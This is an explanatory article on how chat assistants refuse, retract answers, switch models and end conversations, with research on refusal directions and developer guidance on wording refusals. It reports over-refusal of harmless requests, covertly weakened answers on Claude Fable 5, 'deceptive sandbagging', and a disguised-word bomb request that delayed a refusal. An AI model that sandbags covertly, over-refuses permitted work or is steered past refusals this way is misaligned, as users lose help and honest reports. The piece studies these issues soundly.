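# How chat assistants refuse, end conversations and retract answers

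## In what ways can a chat assistant decline to continue?

A chat assistant is a computer program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot, that replies to typed messages with text from a language model. Developers do not want these programs to answer everything, so they have built several ways to stop them. The assistant may refuse a request in a sentence or two. A half-written answer may also disappear, a weaker model may take over, or the whole conversation may close. These events can look similar on the screen, but different parts of the product cause them.

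One Reddit user saw an answer disappear after asking Microsoft's Copilot what the slang word "gyatt" means. 404 Media reported in *Microsoft’s AI Will Delete Its Own Answers Before Your Eyes* that Copilot began a good definition (people use the word in admiration, mostly of large buttocks), stopped mid-sentence, deleted everything and displayed a stock message: "Hmm…let's try a different topic. Sorry about that." Some other part of the product, rather than the language model, probably deleted the answer, because a language model only adds text to the end of what it has already written and cannot erase text from a screen.

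### The parts of the product

The language model writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and uses all of that text to produce the next. An app can show the text as the model produces it, which is called streaming, or wait until the answer is finished. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide, a joke about atoms arrives as "Why", then "don't", then "scientists", and so on. Streaming lets people start reading before the model has finished the answer, but OpenAI warns developers that partial text is harder to moderate than finished text.

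The model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the product places before the conversation and that the user normally doesn't see. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report for the model, OpenAI trains GPT-5 to follow system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages. A developer message is text that a company building on the model attaches to every prompt from its own users. A company that sells a homework helper can therefore instruct the model to avoid a subject, and a pupil who brings it up may get a refusal that has nothing to do with danger.

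Safety classifiers are separate models that read the user's message or the assistant's answer and can block it. GPT-5 uses two in sequence for biological risks. A fast classifier identifies content that concerns biology. A slower reasoning model then determines where that content falls in OpenAI's list of biological threats, and therefore whether the user may see it. The two classifiers check user messages, calls to outside tools and the final answer.

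OpenAI added this layer because training the model is not enough. When specialists with doctorates in relevant fields tried to get dangerous biology out of GPT-5's main reasoning model, it responded safely to about 92% of their prompts, which left the rest to the classifiers. The classifiers also make mistakes. On a test set that OpenAI deliberately made hard, the second classifier caught about 84% of the dangerous material, and roughly a third of what it flagged was other biology. OpenAI accepted these false alarms so that the classifier would miss less.

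Routing software decides which model gets the message. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 launched with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needed and any explicit request from the user. The last part is the interface, the app or web page that displays the text, can remove it, and adds buttons and notices. Other companies' programs bypass this interface and reach the model through an API (application programming interface), a connection over which software sends text and receives text and status codes.

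### Eight outcomes

The table lists the outcomes in order of how much they affect, from one reply to everything the user does with the product. A refusal notice is the text a user sees when the product blocks a request or an answer, regardless of who or what wrote the notice.

| Outcome | Which part decides | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal**: the model itself declines all or part of the request | The model, through its training and the system prompt | An ordinary reply that declines |
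| **Safe completion**: the model gives as much help as the safety rules allow, in place of a yes or no | The model | An answer, often a general one |
| **Blocked input**: the product stops the request before any answer appears | A classifier that reads the request | A refusal notice or an error |
| **Mid-answer stop**: the answer ends early and its text stays | A classifier that reads the answer | A fragment, perhaps with a notice |
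| **Retraction**: the product removes or replaces text that the user has already seen | A classifier rejects the text and the interface deletes it | An answer that vanishes, usually with a stock line in its place |
| **Switch to a fallback model**: a second model answers when the product blocks the first | A classifier blocks and the routing software picks the second model | An answer, with or without a note on who wrote it |
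| **Conversation ending**: the thread closes to new messages | The model or the product's software | A closed thread, though a new one may be possible |
| **Account suspension**: the user loses access | The developer's monitoring systems and staff | Errors or a lockout in every conversation |

### One chemistry question on its way through

A student might ask why some compounds in a toxic family are much more poisonous than others. Textbooks cover this in general terms, but a detailed enough answer might help someone do harm. Developers call such subjects dual-use.

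A user's earlier requests can affect how a new one is handled. According to a help page OpenAI wrote at the time of its GPT-5.6 models, a run of risky-looking requests about biology or cybersecurity can lead to extra checks on every request from the account for a while, whatever the subject. The user would see a notice that the request "requires additional safety checks", followed by either the answer or the line "This content can't be shown". OpenAI repeats in a later version of the page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, that such a notice does not by itself mean the company has found a violation.

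Next a classifier reads the question. With Claude, the result depends on which model the student has picked. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists toxicology and molecular design among the dual-use areas where requests to Opus 5.5 fall back to the less capable Opus 5. Opus 5 has no such fallback for chemistry, and its safeguards there resemble those of the older Opus 4.8, so a student who had chosen Opus 5 from the start might not have noticed anything. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memories, so a PDF the student attached could trigger the switch even if the question would not.

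When the Claude app switches models, it re-runs the question on the second model, shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. It then stays with that model until the student changes back. If the student has turned automatic switching off, the conversation pauses instead, and the student can edit the question or send it to the weaker model manually. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning without falling back to a second model. According to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 help page, the user has to click a button to retry a request on a faster, less capable model.

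If the question gets through, the model's training determines how it replies. OpenAI trained GPT-5's reasoning models to refuse any help with biological weapons and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. The models can still give a safe completion, from which the student would probably learn in broad terms how such compounds act on the body but get nothing resembling a procedure. OpenAI justifies this approach by arguing that a yes-or-no rule works badly for questions whose purpose is unclear, since a general answer can be harmless where a detailed one is not.

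The same model could answer a question fully for one user but not for another. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that, for users it has flagged as potentially high risk, the company can make GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuse more readily.

A classifier may check an answer as the model writes it, and OpenAI may interrupt the answer if the classifier detects harmful information. The app's software then determines what happens to the text already on the user's screen. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* page advises developers to treat any partial text as incomplete and discard it. The same classifier signal can therefore lead to a retraction, if the app removes text it has already displayed, or a mid-answer stop, if it leaves that text in place. In *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, Li (2025) observed DeepSeek retracting answers within two seconds of completing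 them.

OpenAI describes a more cautious arrangement in its guide to safety checks. If a user may be violating its policies, the company can delay streaming the answer until further checks are complete. If the answer fails them, none of it appears. To the student, this would look just like a blocked input, even if the model had written a complete answer.

The fallback model can also take over at this stage. When a developer streams Claude's answers and has set up Anthropic's server-side fallback, the second model continues the first model's partial answer, so two models may write a single explanation of toxicity. Without streaming, the second model starts over, and the answer doesn't include the first attempt.

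All of this leaves the student free to ask something else in the same thread, whereas ending the conversation does not. In some products the model can close the thread, and in others a rule in the software does it. A single question about toxic compounds would be unlikely to lead to either.

Account suspension also normally takes more than one question. OpenAI uses automated systems and human review to find and ban people who try to use GPT-5 to create a biological threat, and in extreme cases it may notify the police. When people use GPT-5 through another company's app, OpenAI asks that company to attach a "safety identifier", a stable code for each user. OpenAI can then block one user's code without blocking the company's other customers, but it cannot currently undo the block. The codes are optional. If OpenAI detects suspicious cybersecurity activity from a company that does not use them,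 it may temporarily cut off the whole company, and the student could lose access because of what another user typed.

### Whose words are on the screen

A refusal that the model wrote and a notice that software inserted usually appear in the same place and often sound alike. A model could easily have written DeepSeek's stock line, which begins "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope" (Fortune, 2025). Wording that never changes from one topic to the next hints that software supplied it, as does an apology that replaces a good answer. When a notice appears before any answer, the user has very little evidence of its source. Asking the assistant may not help either. NZ Herald reported that when somebody responded to one of DeepSeek's deletions with "Are you sure?", the chatbot went back to an earlier question and stood by its original answer. That is one anecdote, but it is consistent with the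 model never having refused.

App developers often know more, because the API returns codes along with the text, but the wording of these codes is also misleading. When one of Anthropic's classifiers blocks a request, the API returns a successful response with the stop reason "refusal", even though a separate classifier, not the model, made the decision. Judging from the documentation, the API appears to treat a refusal in the model's own words as an ordinary answer. According to an older version of Anthropic's documentation, the API sent no explanatory message with a block, so the app's developer had to write one. The student's apology could therefore have come from a company that had no part in the decision.

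A product can also hold back without notifying the user. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI systems, and users could not see this happening. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and that after a day of protest it apologised and promised to make the limits visible. This fits none of the eight outcomes, because the user gets what looks like a normal answer.

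### The same model in an app and through the API

The same model can behave differently from one product to another. The developer's app uses the developer's own system prompt and interface, while a company that uses the API adds its own instructions and builds its own interface. The defaults differ as well. If the student asks Opus 5.5 the toxicity question in the Claude app and a classifier flags it, Opus 5 answers instead. Over the API, automatic switching is off until the customer sets it up, so the same flag returns a status code instead of an answer. The customer may also be charged, because Anthropic bills for biology blocks that occur before any output. It does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and it considers false alarms in that category rare.

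Filters vary with the seller, too. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service with its own filter, which checks both the prompt and the answer and returns an error if the prompt is unsafe. The default settings cover such things as hate, violence and self-harm, and Microsoft says customers can configure all of them. A company using the models can also add its own filter, as OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests. Some filters apply in both the app and the API, such as the biology classifiers that OpenAI runs on all traffic to GPT-5's main reasoning models. But because other filters differ, a tester who gets a full reply to the student's question through an API can't assume the student would get one in the app.

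## What inside the model produces a refusal?

A model writes "I can't help with that" the same way it writes a recipe, so any explanation of a refusal has to come from the model's training and the calculations it performs as it reads and replies.

### How developers train refusals

A model is first trained to predict the next token in a large collection of text. This gives it little tendency to refuse, because a sentence in a book or on a web page usually just continues. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, with an obscure name. The model completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When they asked in a chat message which sport he plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. They attribute the apology to later training,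 in which the model learns to act as an assistant.

That later training usually begins with example conversations. Each example pairs a request with a suitable reply, which may be a refusal, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar replies. Next, people or other models compare two replies to the same request, and training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes both stages for Tulu 3, an open model with public training data. Its safety examples cover 36 topics, and 11 of those concern people treating the model as a human, such as by asking about its personal preferences. Others cover questions that are too incomplete to answer. Tulu 3 therefore learned to decline for many reasons besides danger. The companies behind Claude, GPT and Gemini have published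 little of their preference data.

Ratings are slow to collect, and a change of policy can make old ones useless. Developers can instead write rules for good replies, for example that a refusal should apologise briefly and not lecture the user. A grading model checks each reply against these rules, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) favours the replies that score well. Developers can also train the model to reason over the policy before it answers. It learns from examples that include written reasoning about the relevant rules, and later has to recall those rules without seeing them. Developers hope it will work out which rule applies to an unfamiliar request, whereas a model trained only on example replies might react to a superficial resemblance to requests it has seen.

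Researchers know less about what this training changes inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to a recognisable concept. Some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to a specific danger, such as a hacker's backdoor, in any kind of text. These activate more general features that respond to harmful requests, mostly in chats, and the general features trigger a refusal. When they searched for features using only ordinary documents, they found very few that concerned refusal. They suggest that the model learns about many kinds of harm in its first round of training, and that later rounds connect this knowledge to refusal. Sometimes the model also has to infer that a request is harmful. Claude will write an advertisement for bleach or for ammonia, but it refuses to write one for cleaning with both, because the mixture gives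 off a toxic gas.

### The refusal direction

A model converts each token in a request into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates that list at each layer. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, uses 4,096 activations for each token at each layer, so researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues compared these points for harmful and harmless requests. They averaged the activations over a set of harmful requests, did the same for a set of harmless ones at the same layer and token position, and subtracted one average from the other:

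$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result, *r*, is the refusal direction. When the researchers added it to a model's activations, the model refused harmless requests. They reported such a direction in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later reported that adding a refusal direction at the most effective layer of Llama 3 8B made the model refuse every harmless instruction in the test.

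This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the activations changed the model's behaviour. But it doesn't show what the direction represents. The harmful requests in such an experiment differ from the harmless ones in two ways: they concern something dangerous, and the model refuses them. Subtracting the averages captures both differences, so the direction might represent danger, the decision to refuse, or a mix of the two.

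### Recognising harm and refusing

Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal by studying the model's mistakes, in which it answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. They examined the internal states of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's text and at the last token that the chat format adds after it, just before the reply begins. At each position, they averaged the states for harmful requests that the model had refused and, separately, for harmless requests that it had answered. Then they checked which average the mistakes were closer to.

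At the end of the user's text, harmless requests that the model went on to refuse mostly lay closer to other harmless requests, and harmful requests that it went on to answer mostly lay closer to other harmful ones. A few tokens later, just before the reply, the requests grouped by whether the model was about to refuse them, so the harmless requests it would refuse now lay with the refused harmful ones.

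A second experiment tested whether the two signals have different effects. The researchers computed a harmfulness direction from the end of the user's text and a refusal direction from the point just before the reply. They then gave the model harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether each request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction made the model switch from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". If both directions represented the same thing, they should have had the same effect on the answer.

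An experiment with medical requests supports the same conclusion, but only weakly because it covered just 20 requests. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) looked for safety concerns and refusal language in what it calls verbalized thoughts, both while the model read an unsafe clinical request and while it replied. Safety concerns appeared during reading. Of the 14 requests the model refused, refusal language appeared during reading for only 5, but during the reply for all 14. The model complied with the six other harmful requests even though the same safety concerns had appeared for those too.

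These results are fairly encouraging for over-refusal, where a model refuses a request that the developer's rules would allow. A model that refuses to explain how to kill the lights may already have classed the question as harmless. The fault would then lie in the step from recognising harm to refusing, and a developer could try to fix that step without making the model worse at recognising harm.

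Zhao and colleagues built a detector that reads only the model's internal harmfulness signal and ignores its reply. Among harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, the detector correctly labelled 100% as harmless in Llama 2, 79% in Llama 3 and 92% in Qwen2. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, correctly labelled 84%, 50% and 50% of the same requests. The detector was less accurate on harmful requests that the models had wrongly answered. It identified 94% of those in Llama 2 but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2, so the internal signal in the two newer models was often wrong as well.

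There is also evidence that over-refusal has no single cause. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B legitimate tasks involving unpleasant text, such as translating a sentence about poison gas or rating the sentiment of a violent question. The shift in activations that separated wrongly refused requests from answered ones differed from task to task. On average, it overlapped only partly with the refusal direction for harmful requests (a cosine similarity of 0.41, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Weakening the general refusal direction reduced warranted refusals more than mistaken ones. Corrections fitted to each task removed the mistaken refusals and preserved more of the warranted ones.

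The two studies partly conflict. Just before the reply, the model's internal representations of wrongly refused requests were close to those of refused harmful requests in Zhao's experiment, but close to those of answered requests for the same task in Maskey's. The most likely reason is that Zhao's wrongly refused prompts were single questions, while Maskey's belonged to five different tasks. The difference between tasks, such as translating and deciphering a text, may outweigh the difference between refusing and answering. Both studies used small open models, so a developer would have to check whether a larger commercial model works the same way.

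### One direction or several?

The original account also treats refusal as one thing, but an assistant may decline because it lacks the information, because the request is dangerous or because the question makes no sense. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were nearly unrelated. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals over missing information.

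Yet adding any of these directions had much the same effect. As Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B refused more of the harmful requests, they also refused more of the harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model declined, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing context. Joad and colleagues explain this by proposing that all kinds of refusal share a core of features, and that particular kinds also have features of their own. This would account for why the single-direction experiments worked, since almost any refusal direction would include part of the shared core.

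Chat assistants also refuse harmless questions when they lack the information to answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that appear to be active by default in chats. Features for familiar people and subjects suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball" because his name triggers this suppression. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't trigger it, so the model apologises. This mechanism can fail, as it did when the model was asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The model partly suppressed its "can't answer" features, apparently because his name was familiar, and named a paper he did not write.

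In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals for safety. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched questions. In each set, one question asked for something the model could not know, one asked for something it should not provide, and the other two were answerable versions of these. They tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, along with versions of each that they had further trained to refuse. The directions in the models' activations for the two kinds of refusal were strongly aligned, with cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most.

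The overlap was uneven, though. A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals from the activations also identified refusals from ignorance with 80 to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on refusals from ignorance was only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where chance is about 50%. The signals that distinguish the two kinds of refusal emerged mainly in the later layers. Son and colleagues conclude that the model determines that it will refuse before it determines why. If so, the reason an assistant gives may come from a later stage of processing than the refusal itself.

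These are all small open models. Lindsey and colleagues came closest to checking a commercial one when they ran 200 harmful prompts through Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found several dozen features that consistently influenced its refusals and fell loosely into groups by meaning, which suggested to them something more complicated than a single yes-or-no detector. This fits work by Wollschläger and colleagues, which *Minionese* (2026) summarises as finding families of directions that can each produce a refusal. A single direction still seems a good description of what happens when someone pushes a model towards refusing, but not of everything the model does to produce a refusal.

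### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it replies, and that text becomes part of the input for its answer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026), which tested only DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, found that refusal in that model depended on both its activations and its written reasoning. The reasoning could partly restore a refusal signal that the researchers had weakened elsewhere.

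Whether a reasoning model refuses may depend most on the end of its reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a simple classifier to score, token by token, how strongly a model's activations pointed to a refusal. In reasoning models that did badly on safety tests, the score dropped abruptly at the last few tokens of the reasoning, and the model then complied. In Phi and Qwen3-thinking, which did better on those tests, the score fell little or not at all, and sometimes rose.

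A model can also refuse without reasoning first. Rager and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to reason, and found that in 96% of the refusals they examined, its reasoning ended as soon as it began. But when they forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three. The empty reasoning also appeared before some short, ordinary answers, which suggests that it often accompanies refusals but doesn't cause them.

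### Why a refusal can come late

Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that safety training mostly shapes the first few tokens of a reply. But an assistant sometimes begins to comply and refuses a sentence later. Lindsey and colleagues traced one such case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a request for bomb-making instructions that disguised the word "bomb".

With the undisguised request, the model refuses at once. The words "make" and "bomb" together activate features for making a bomb, these activate features for harmful requests, and those lead to the "I" with which Claude usually begins a refusal. The disguised request went differently:

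1. The model assembled the hidden word from fragments, each of which raised the probability of part of the output. It had no internal representation of a bomb until it had written the word, and so nothing for the harmful-request features to respond to.
2. Once the word was there, features for bombs became active, but the model did not connect them with the user's request for instructions. The two most relevant refusal features reached only about 30% and 10% of their strength in the direct request. When the researchers artificially switched on a feature for making a bomb at this point, the model could refuse immediately.
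3. The model then began its instructions with "To make a bomb", largely by copying and following grammar. This restated the request in plain words, and the features for making a bomb rose to roughly 80% of their strength in the direct request.
4. Two tendencies now competed, to refuse and to finish the explanation. The probability of starting a refusal straight away was only about 5%. One word later, about 30% of possible continuations still avoided giving specifics. After the model had named its first ingredient, it was very likely to continue the list until the end of the sentence or clause.
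5. At the full stop, features that mark a new sentence combined with the harmful-request features to produce "However", and the model said it could not provide detailed instructions.

The delay therefore has two parts. At first, the model had not pieced the request together. Once it had, stopping mid-list would have left a badly formed sentence, which a model trained on written text rarely produces. It could switch to a refusal after the full stop without breaking the sentence.

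The last step is the least certain. When the researchers tested it by suppressing the new-sentence features, the outcome depended on whether they also let the model's attention change. Attention carries information from one token to another, and their method does not trace how it forms. The account also rests on one prompt and one model, and the researchers say their method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. I trust the general pattern more than the exact percentages.

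A late refusal looks like a partial answer followed by an apology. Unlike a mid-answer stop, it doesn't require a classifier to intervene, because the model writes the apology itself. The partial answer also stays in place, although researchers have trained some models to discard unsafe text and start again.

The same tendency to produce a well-formed sentence can prolong a mistaken refusal. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which the company compares to informal remarks at a lab meeting, describes a harmless question about how to detect a bomb, with the letters of "bomb" spaced out. Claude 3.5 Haiku replied that it does not provide advice about "creating explosives or weapons", although the user hadn't asked for any. Using a closely related prompt, the researchers traced where the word "creating" came from. After "I do not provide", the sentence needed an object, and the model combined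 the idea of a bomb with a plausible bad thing to do with one. When the researchers suppressed the refusal features at that point, the sentence continued with "bomb detection", the subject of the user's question.

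## What should a refusal say, according to developers and users?

A behaviour specification is a developer's published document on how its models should act. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. In their guidance on declining, the two companies mostly agree. Both want the model to be open about not helping, but they are less strict about whether it explains why.

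The right wording also depends on what is wrong with the request. *Broadening the scope of noncompliance*, a post from the American research institute Ai2, describes suitable replies that range from a direct refusal, to an admission that the model can't do the task, to a disclaimer. Someone who asks a chatbot to name Earth's two moons needs a correction, and someone who asks it what being human is like needs a reminder that it isn't human, so "I cannot assist with this" would be a poor reply to either.

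### What OpenAI asks for

Under the first draft of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, a refusal would ideally mention the rule the model was following, according to Silicon's *OpenAI livre les clés du cadrage de ses modèles*, a French news report. The model was also supposed to assume good intentions by default. For example, it was not supposed to refuse a request just because the text would make a competitor look bad.

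In the April version of its instructions for models, OpenAI (2025) told them to obey users and developers except in categories that require "refusal or extra caution". By October, OpenAI (2025) had changed this phrase to "refusal or safe completion". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the new refusal style dates from September 2025 and should make replies near safety limits more helpful and transparent.

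Under another rule in the October 2025 version, a model that cannot fulfil an instruction should say so explicitly and try to follow the remaining ones, refusing outright only if there is no way to proceed. This rule comes directly after a sentence about tasks beyond the model's abilities, so OpenAI may have had inability in mind more than danger. The approach is still sensible in both cases. If somebody asks for five things and one is off limits, the model should name that one and do the other four.

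OpenAI cautions that fully explaining a refusal could reveal privileged information, such as a company's hidden instructions to the model. The homework helper from the first section might have to tell a pupil that it can't discuss a subject and leave out that the company told it not to.

OpenAI promises ChatGPT users transparency about the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour, and says it provides this primarily by publishing the Spec. This helps researchers and journalists more than it helps someone who has just read a one-line refusal, because that person would have to guess which rule applied before they could look it up.

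OpenAI published the latest version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The company therefore reorganised the Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency. It also removed most of the detailed guidance on style. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that the style of a reply should suit each user's language, culture and preferences.

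That argument is easier to accept for ordinary answers than for refusals. People differ in how much warmth or detail they like, but they all need to know whether they got what they asked for. The change probably matters less than it seems, though. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a comparison of the old and new texts, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) considers the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice. OpenAI had also added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" two months earlier, in August.

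In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that teenagers benefit from clearer boundaries. Under these principles, the model should respectfully and transparently refuse to take part in things like dangerous activities or efforts to conceal harm. If there is a credible risk, it should also offer safer alternatives and encourage the teenager to involve a parent or another trusted adult.

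### What Anthropic asks for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes itself as a detailed account of the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude, and says it plays a crucial role in training. Its passage on declining, which Mowshowitz quotes with approval in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, separates two things that OpenAI's wording tends to treat as one.

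Anthropic allows Claude to withhold its reasons for declining if it judges that prudent, but Claude must make clear that it is declining. Anthropic describes this role as a "transparent conscientious objector", somebody who openly refuses to take part and doesn't sabotage the work from inside. If Claude helps with only part of a task, it should either do that part as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. Anthropic uses the term "deceptive sandbagging" for giving a worse answer on purpose while implying that it is the best the model can do.

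The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5, released five months later, are hard to reconcile with this. They leave users with a poor answer and no reason to look for a better one, even if the constitution, read strictly, governs only how Claude should act and not what Anthropic does to Claude's answers. Anthropic's apology suggests that it came to roughly the same view.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly explains that the Spec describes the model and not the entire product, which also includes monitoring and policy enforcement. The Spec's guidance on honest and useful refusals may therefore not cover the stock notices that software inserts. This is a serious gap because those notices are often the least informative messages users see.

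### How to decline without a lecture

The clearest guidance on lecturing concerns a request that the model should fulfil, in which a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. In OpenAI's good example, the model mentions regulation and competition and helps with the plan. In the bad example, it first lists ethical questions for the user to consider, though the user presumably already knows that smoking is harmful. OpenAI includes this case in its guidance on assuming the best about people's intentions.

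The newest Spec extends the idea to choices that affect the user. The model can warn a user that they might later regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually want as a decision they have already made.

Refusing a request on grounds of harm without passing moral judgment is hard, because the refusal already implies that something was wrong with the request. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analysed the language of chatbots' refusals of "unsafe" requests and found that they open contritely and then tend to escalate the exchange with the user. The apology may make things worse, because "I'm sorry" sounds like the start of an ordinary service message but leads into a remark about the user's conduct.

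In its notes for GPT-5.3 Instant, a ChatGPT model updated in March 2026, OpenAI lists fewer "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" among the improvements and says the changes directly reflect user feedback. A refusal that doesn't suggest what to do next is one kind of dead end.

### How safe completions work

A model trained to refuse uses the request to decide whether to answer. That works badly for the student's question in the first section about toxic compounds, because a future pharmacist and a poisoner could type the same sentence, and either answering or refusing will be wrong for one of them.

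OpenAI's alternative is to judge the answer, and *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes two stages of training for this. First, the model learns from examples to reason over the written safety policy. Then reinforcement learning rewards it for helpfulness and penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity. Indirect help also counts, so the model can be rewarded for steering the user towards a safe alternative.

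Some invented numbers show why this changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a grader awards up to 10 points for helpfulness and subtracts points for harm:

| Reply to the student | Helpfulness | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full answer with a procedure for making the compound | 10 | −20 | −10 |
| "I can't help with that" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A general account of how such compounds affect the body | 7 | 0 | 7 |

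The general account is the better response, and it doesn't require the model to work out who is asking. A grader that checked only whether the model had refused a forbidden request would give the flat refusal full marks and might mark the general account as a failure.

The proportional penalty also pushes the model towards smaller mistakes, even when training doesn't eliminate mistakes altogether. If the general account included one slightly risky detail, it might lose 2 points, whereas a working procedure loses 20.

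The reported results fit this reasoning. OpenAI compared safe-completion training with refusal training in controlled experiments, and GPT-5 with o3, an older reasoning model. On dual-use prompts, the safe-completion models were safer and substantially more helpful, and their remaining failures were less severe. Human and automated judges consistently preferred them to the models trained to refuse. The controlled experiments deserve more weight than the comparison of GPT-5 with o3, because those two models differ in many ways besides how they learned to decline. It also matters that OpenAI was testing its own method.

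The reward may not discourage misleading omissions. A grader who looks for helpfulness and harm may be satisfied with a general answer that never mentions what it leaves out. The student would read a fluent page about toxic compounds and might conclude that nothing more specific is known. OpenAI expects safe completions to be more transparent than refusals, but developers also have to reward that transparency or write it into the policy that the model learns to reason over.

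Other researchers want to improve refusals without replacing them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activations while it writes, much like the experiments in the previous section. The method is designed to make refusals more explanatory and constructive while keeping the model's existing boundary between answering and refusing. A developer who must be certain that the model declines some category of request might well prefer this to partial answers, which always carry some risk of including too much.

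### One request, three replies

Suppose a user writes, "I inherited my aunt's small safe and nobody knows the code. How do I get it open?" The request is almost certainly honest, and many assistants would answer it. A cautious one might worry about helping a burglar, and could decline in at least three ways.

- **Flat refusal.** "I can't help with that."
- **Refusal with a reason.** "I can't explain how to open a safe without its code, because I have no way to check who owns it."
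- **Partial answer.** "I won't go into ways of forcing a safe, but you may not need one. Look for the make and serial number and contact the manufacturer, which may be able to supply the code if you can prove the safe is yours. A locksmith can open it too. Have the will or some other proof of ownership ready."

All three are honest in Anthropic's sense, because each makes clear that the assistant is withholding something. The flat refusal is therefore permissible under the constitution, but it does badly by OpenAI's standards because the model could have given plenty of safe help and gave none.

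The refusal with a reason is closest to what OpenAI wanted in 2024, which was for the model to mention the rule. The heir learns what the obstacle is, but is also treated, politely, as a possible thief, which fits poorly with the instruction to assume good intentions. "I don't give instructions for opening safes without the code" would explain nearly as much and be less suggestive of bad intent.

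The partial answer is the best of the three by either company's rules, but only because it opens with "I won't go into ways of forcing a safe". Without those words, the advice would be just as useful, but the heir would not know that the assistant had held anything back. That would do little harm here, because the locksmith will open the safe anyway. It would matter far more to a nurse who asked about drug interactions and got a general answer that looked complete.

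The evidence from users largely supports the same conclusion. People tend to rate a chatbot's reply lower when it refuses, but the drop is smaller when the request is highly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content, and when the refusal is detailed and fits the context. The heir's request isn't very sensitive, so "I can't help with that" would probably annoy them more than it would someone who had asked for help with a crime, who might not mind. OpenAI's human judges preferred safe completions, which also favours a partial answer over a flat refusal.

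Ratings measure which reply people like, and that may not be the reply that serves them best. A person could be happier with a smooth partial answer that hides a gap than with a blunt one that admits it. A developer who trained on ratings alone might therefore remove the sentence that admits the gap, which is what makes the partial answer honest.

### Should the assistant explain itself?

The case for vague refusals is mostly about security. A precise reason shows the user which part of the request led to the refusal, and someone with bad intentions can use that to try again. Each attempt takes little effort, and each explained refusal reveals a little more about the limits. This is presumably part of why Anthropic lets Claude withhold its reasons when that is prudent.

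The reasons given for a refusal may also be untrue. In the small models that Son and colleagues studied, the decision to refuse seemed to form before the reasons for it, so an explanation produced afterwards may be a plausible guess. When asked about detecting explosives, Claude referred to "creating explosives", which was specific but wrong. A shorter refusal would at least not have misled anybody.

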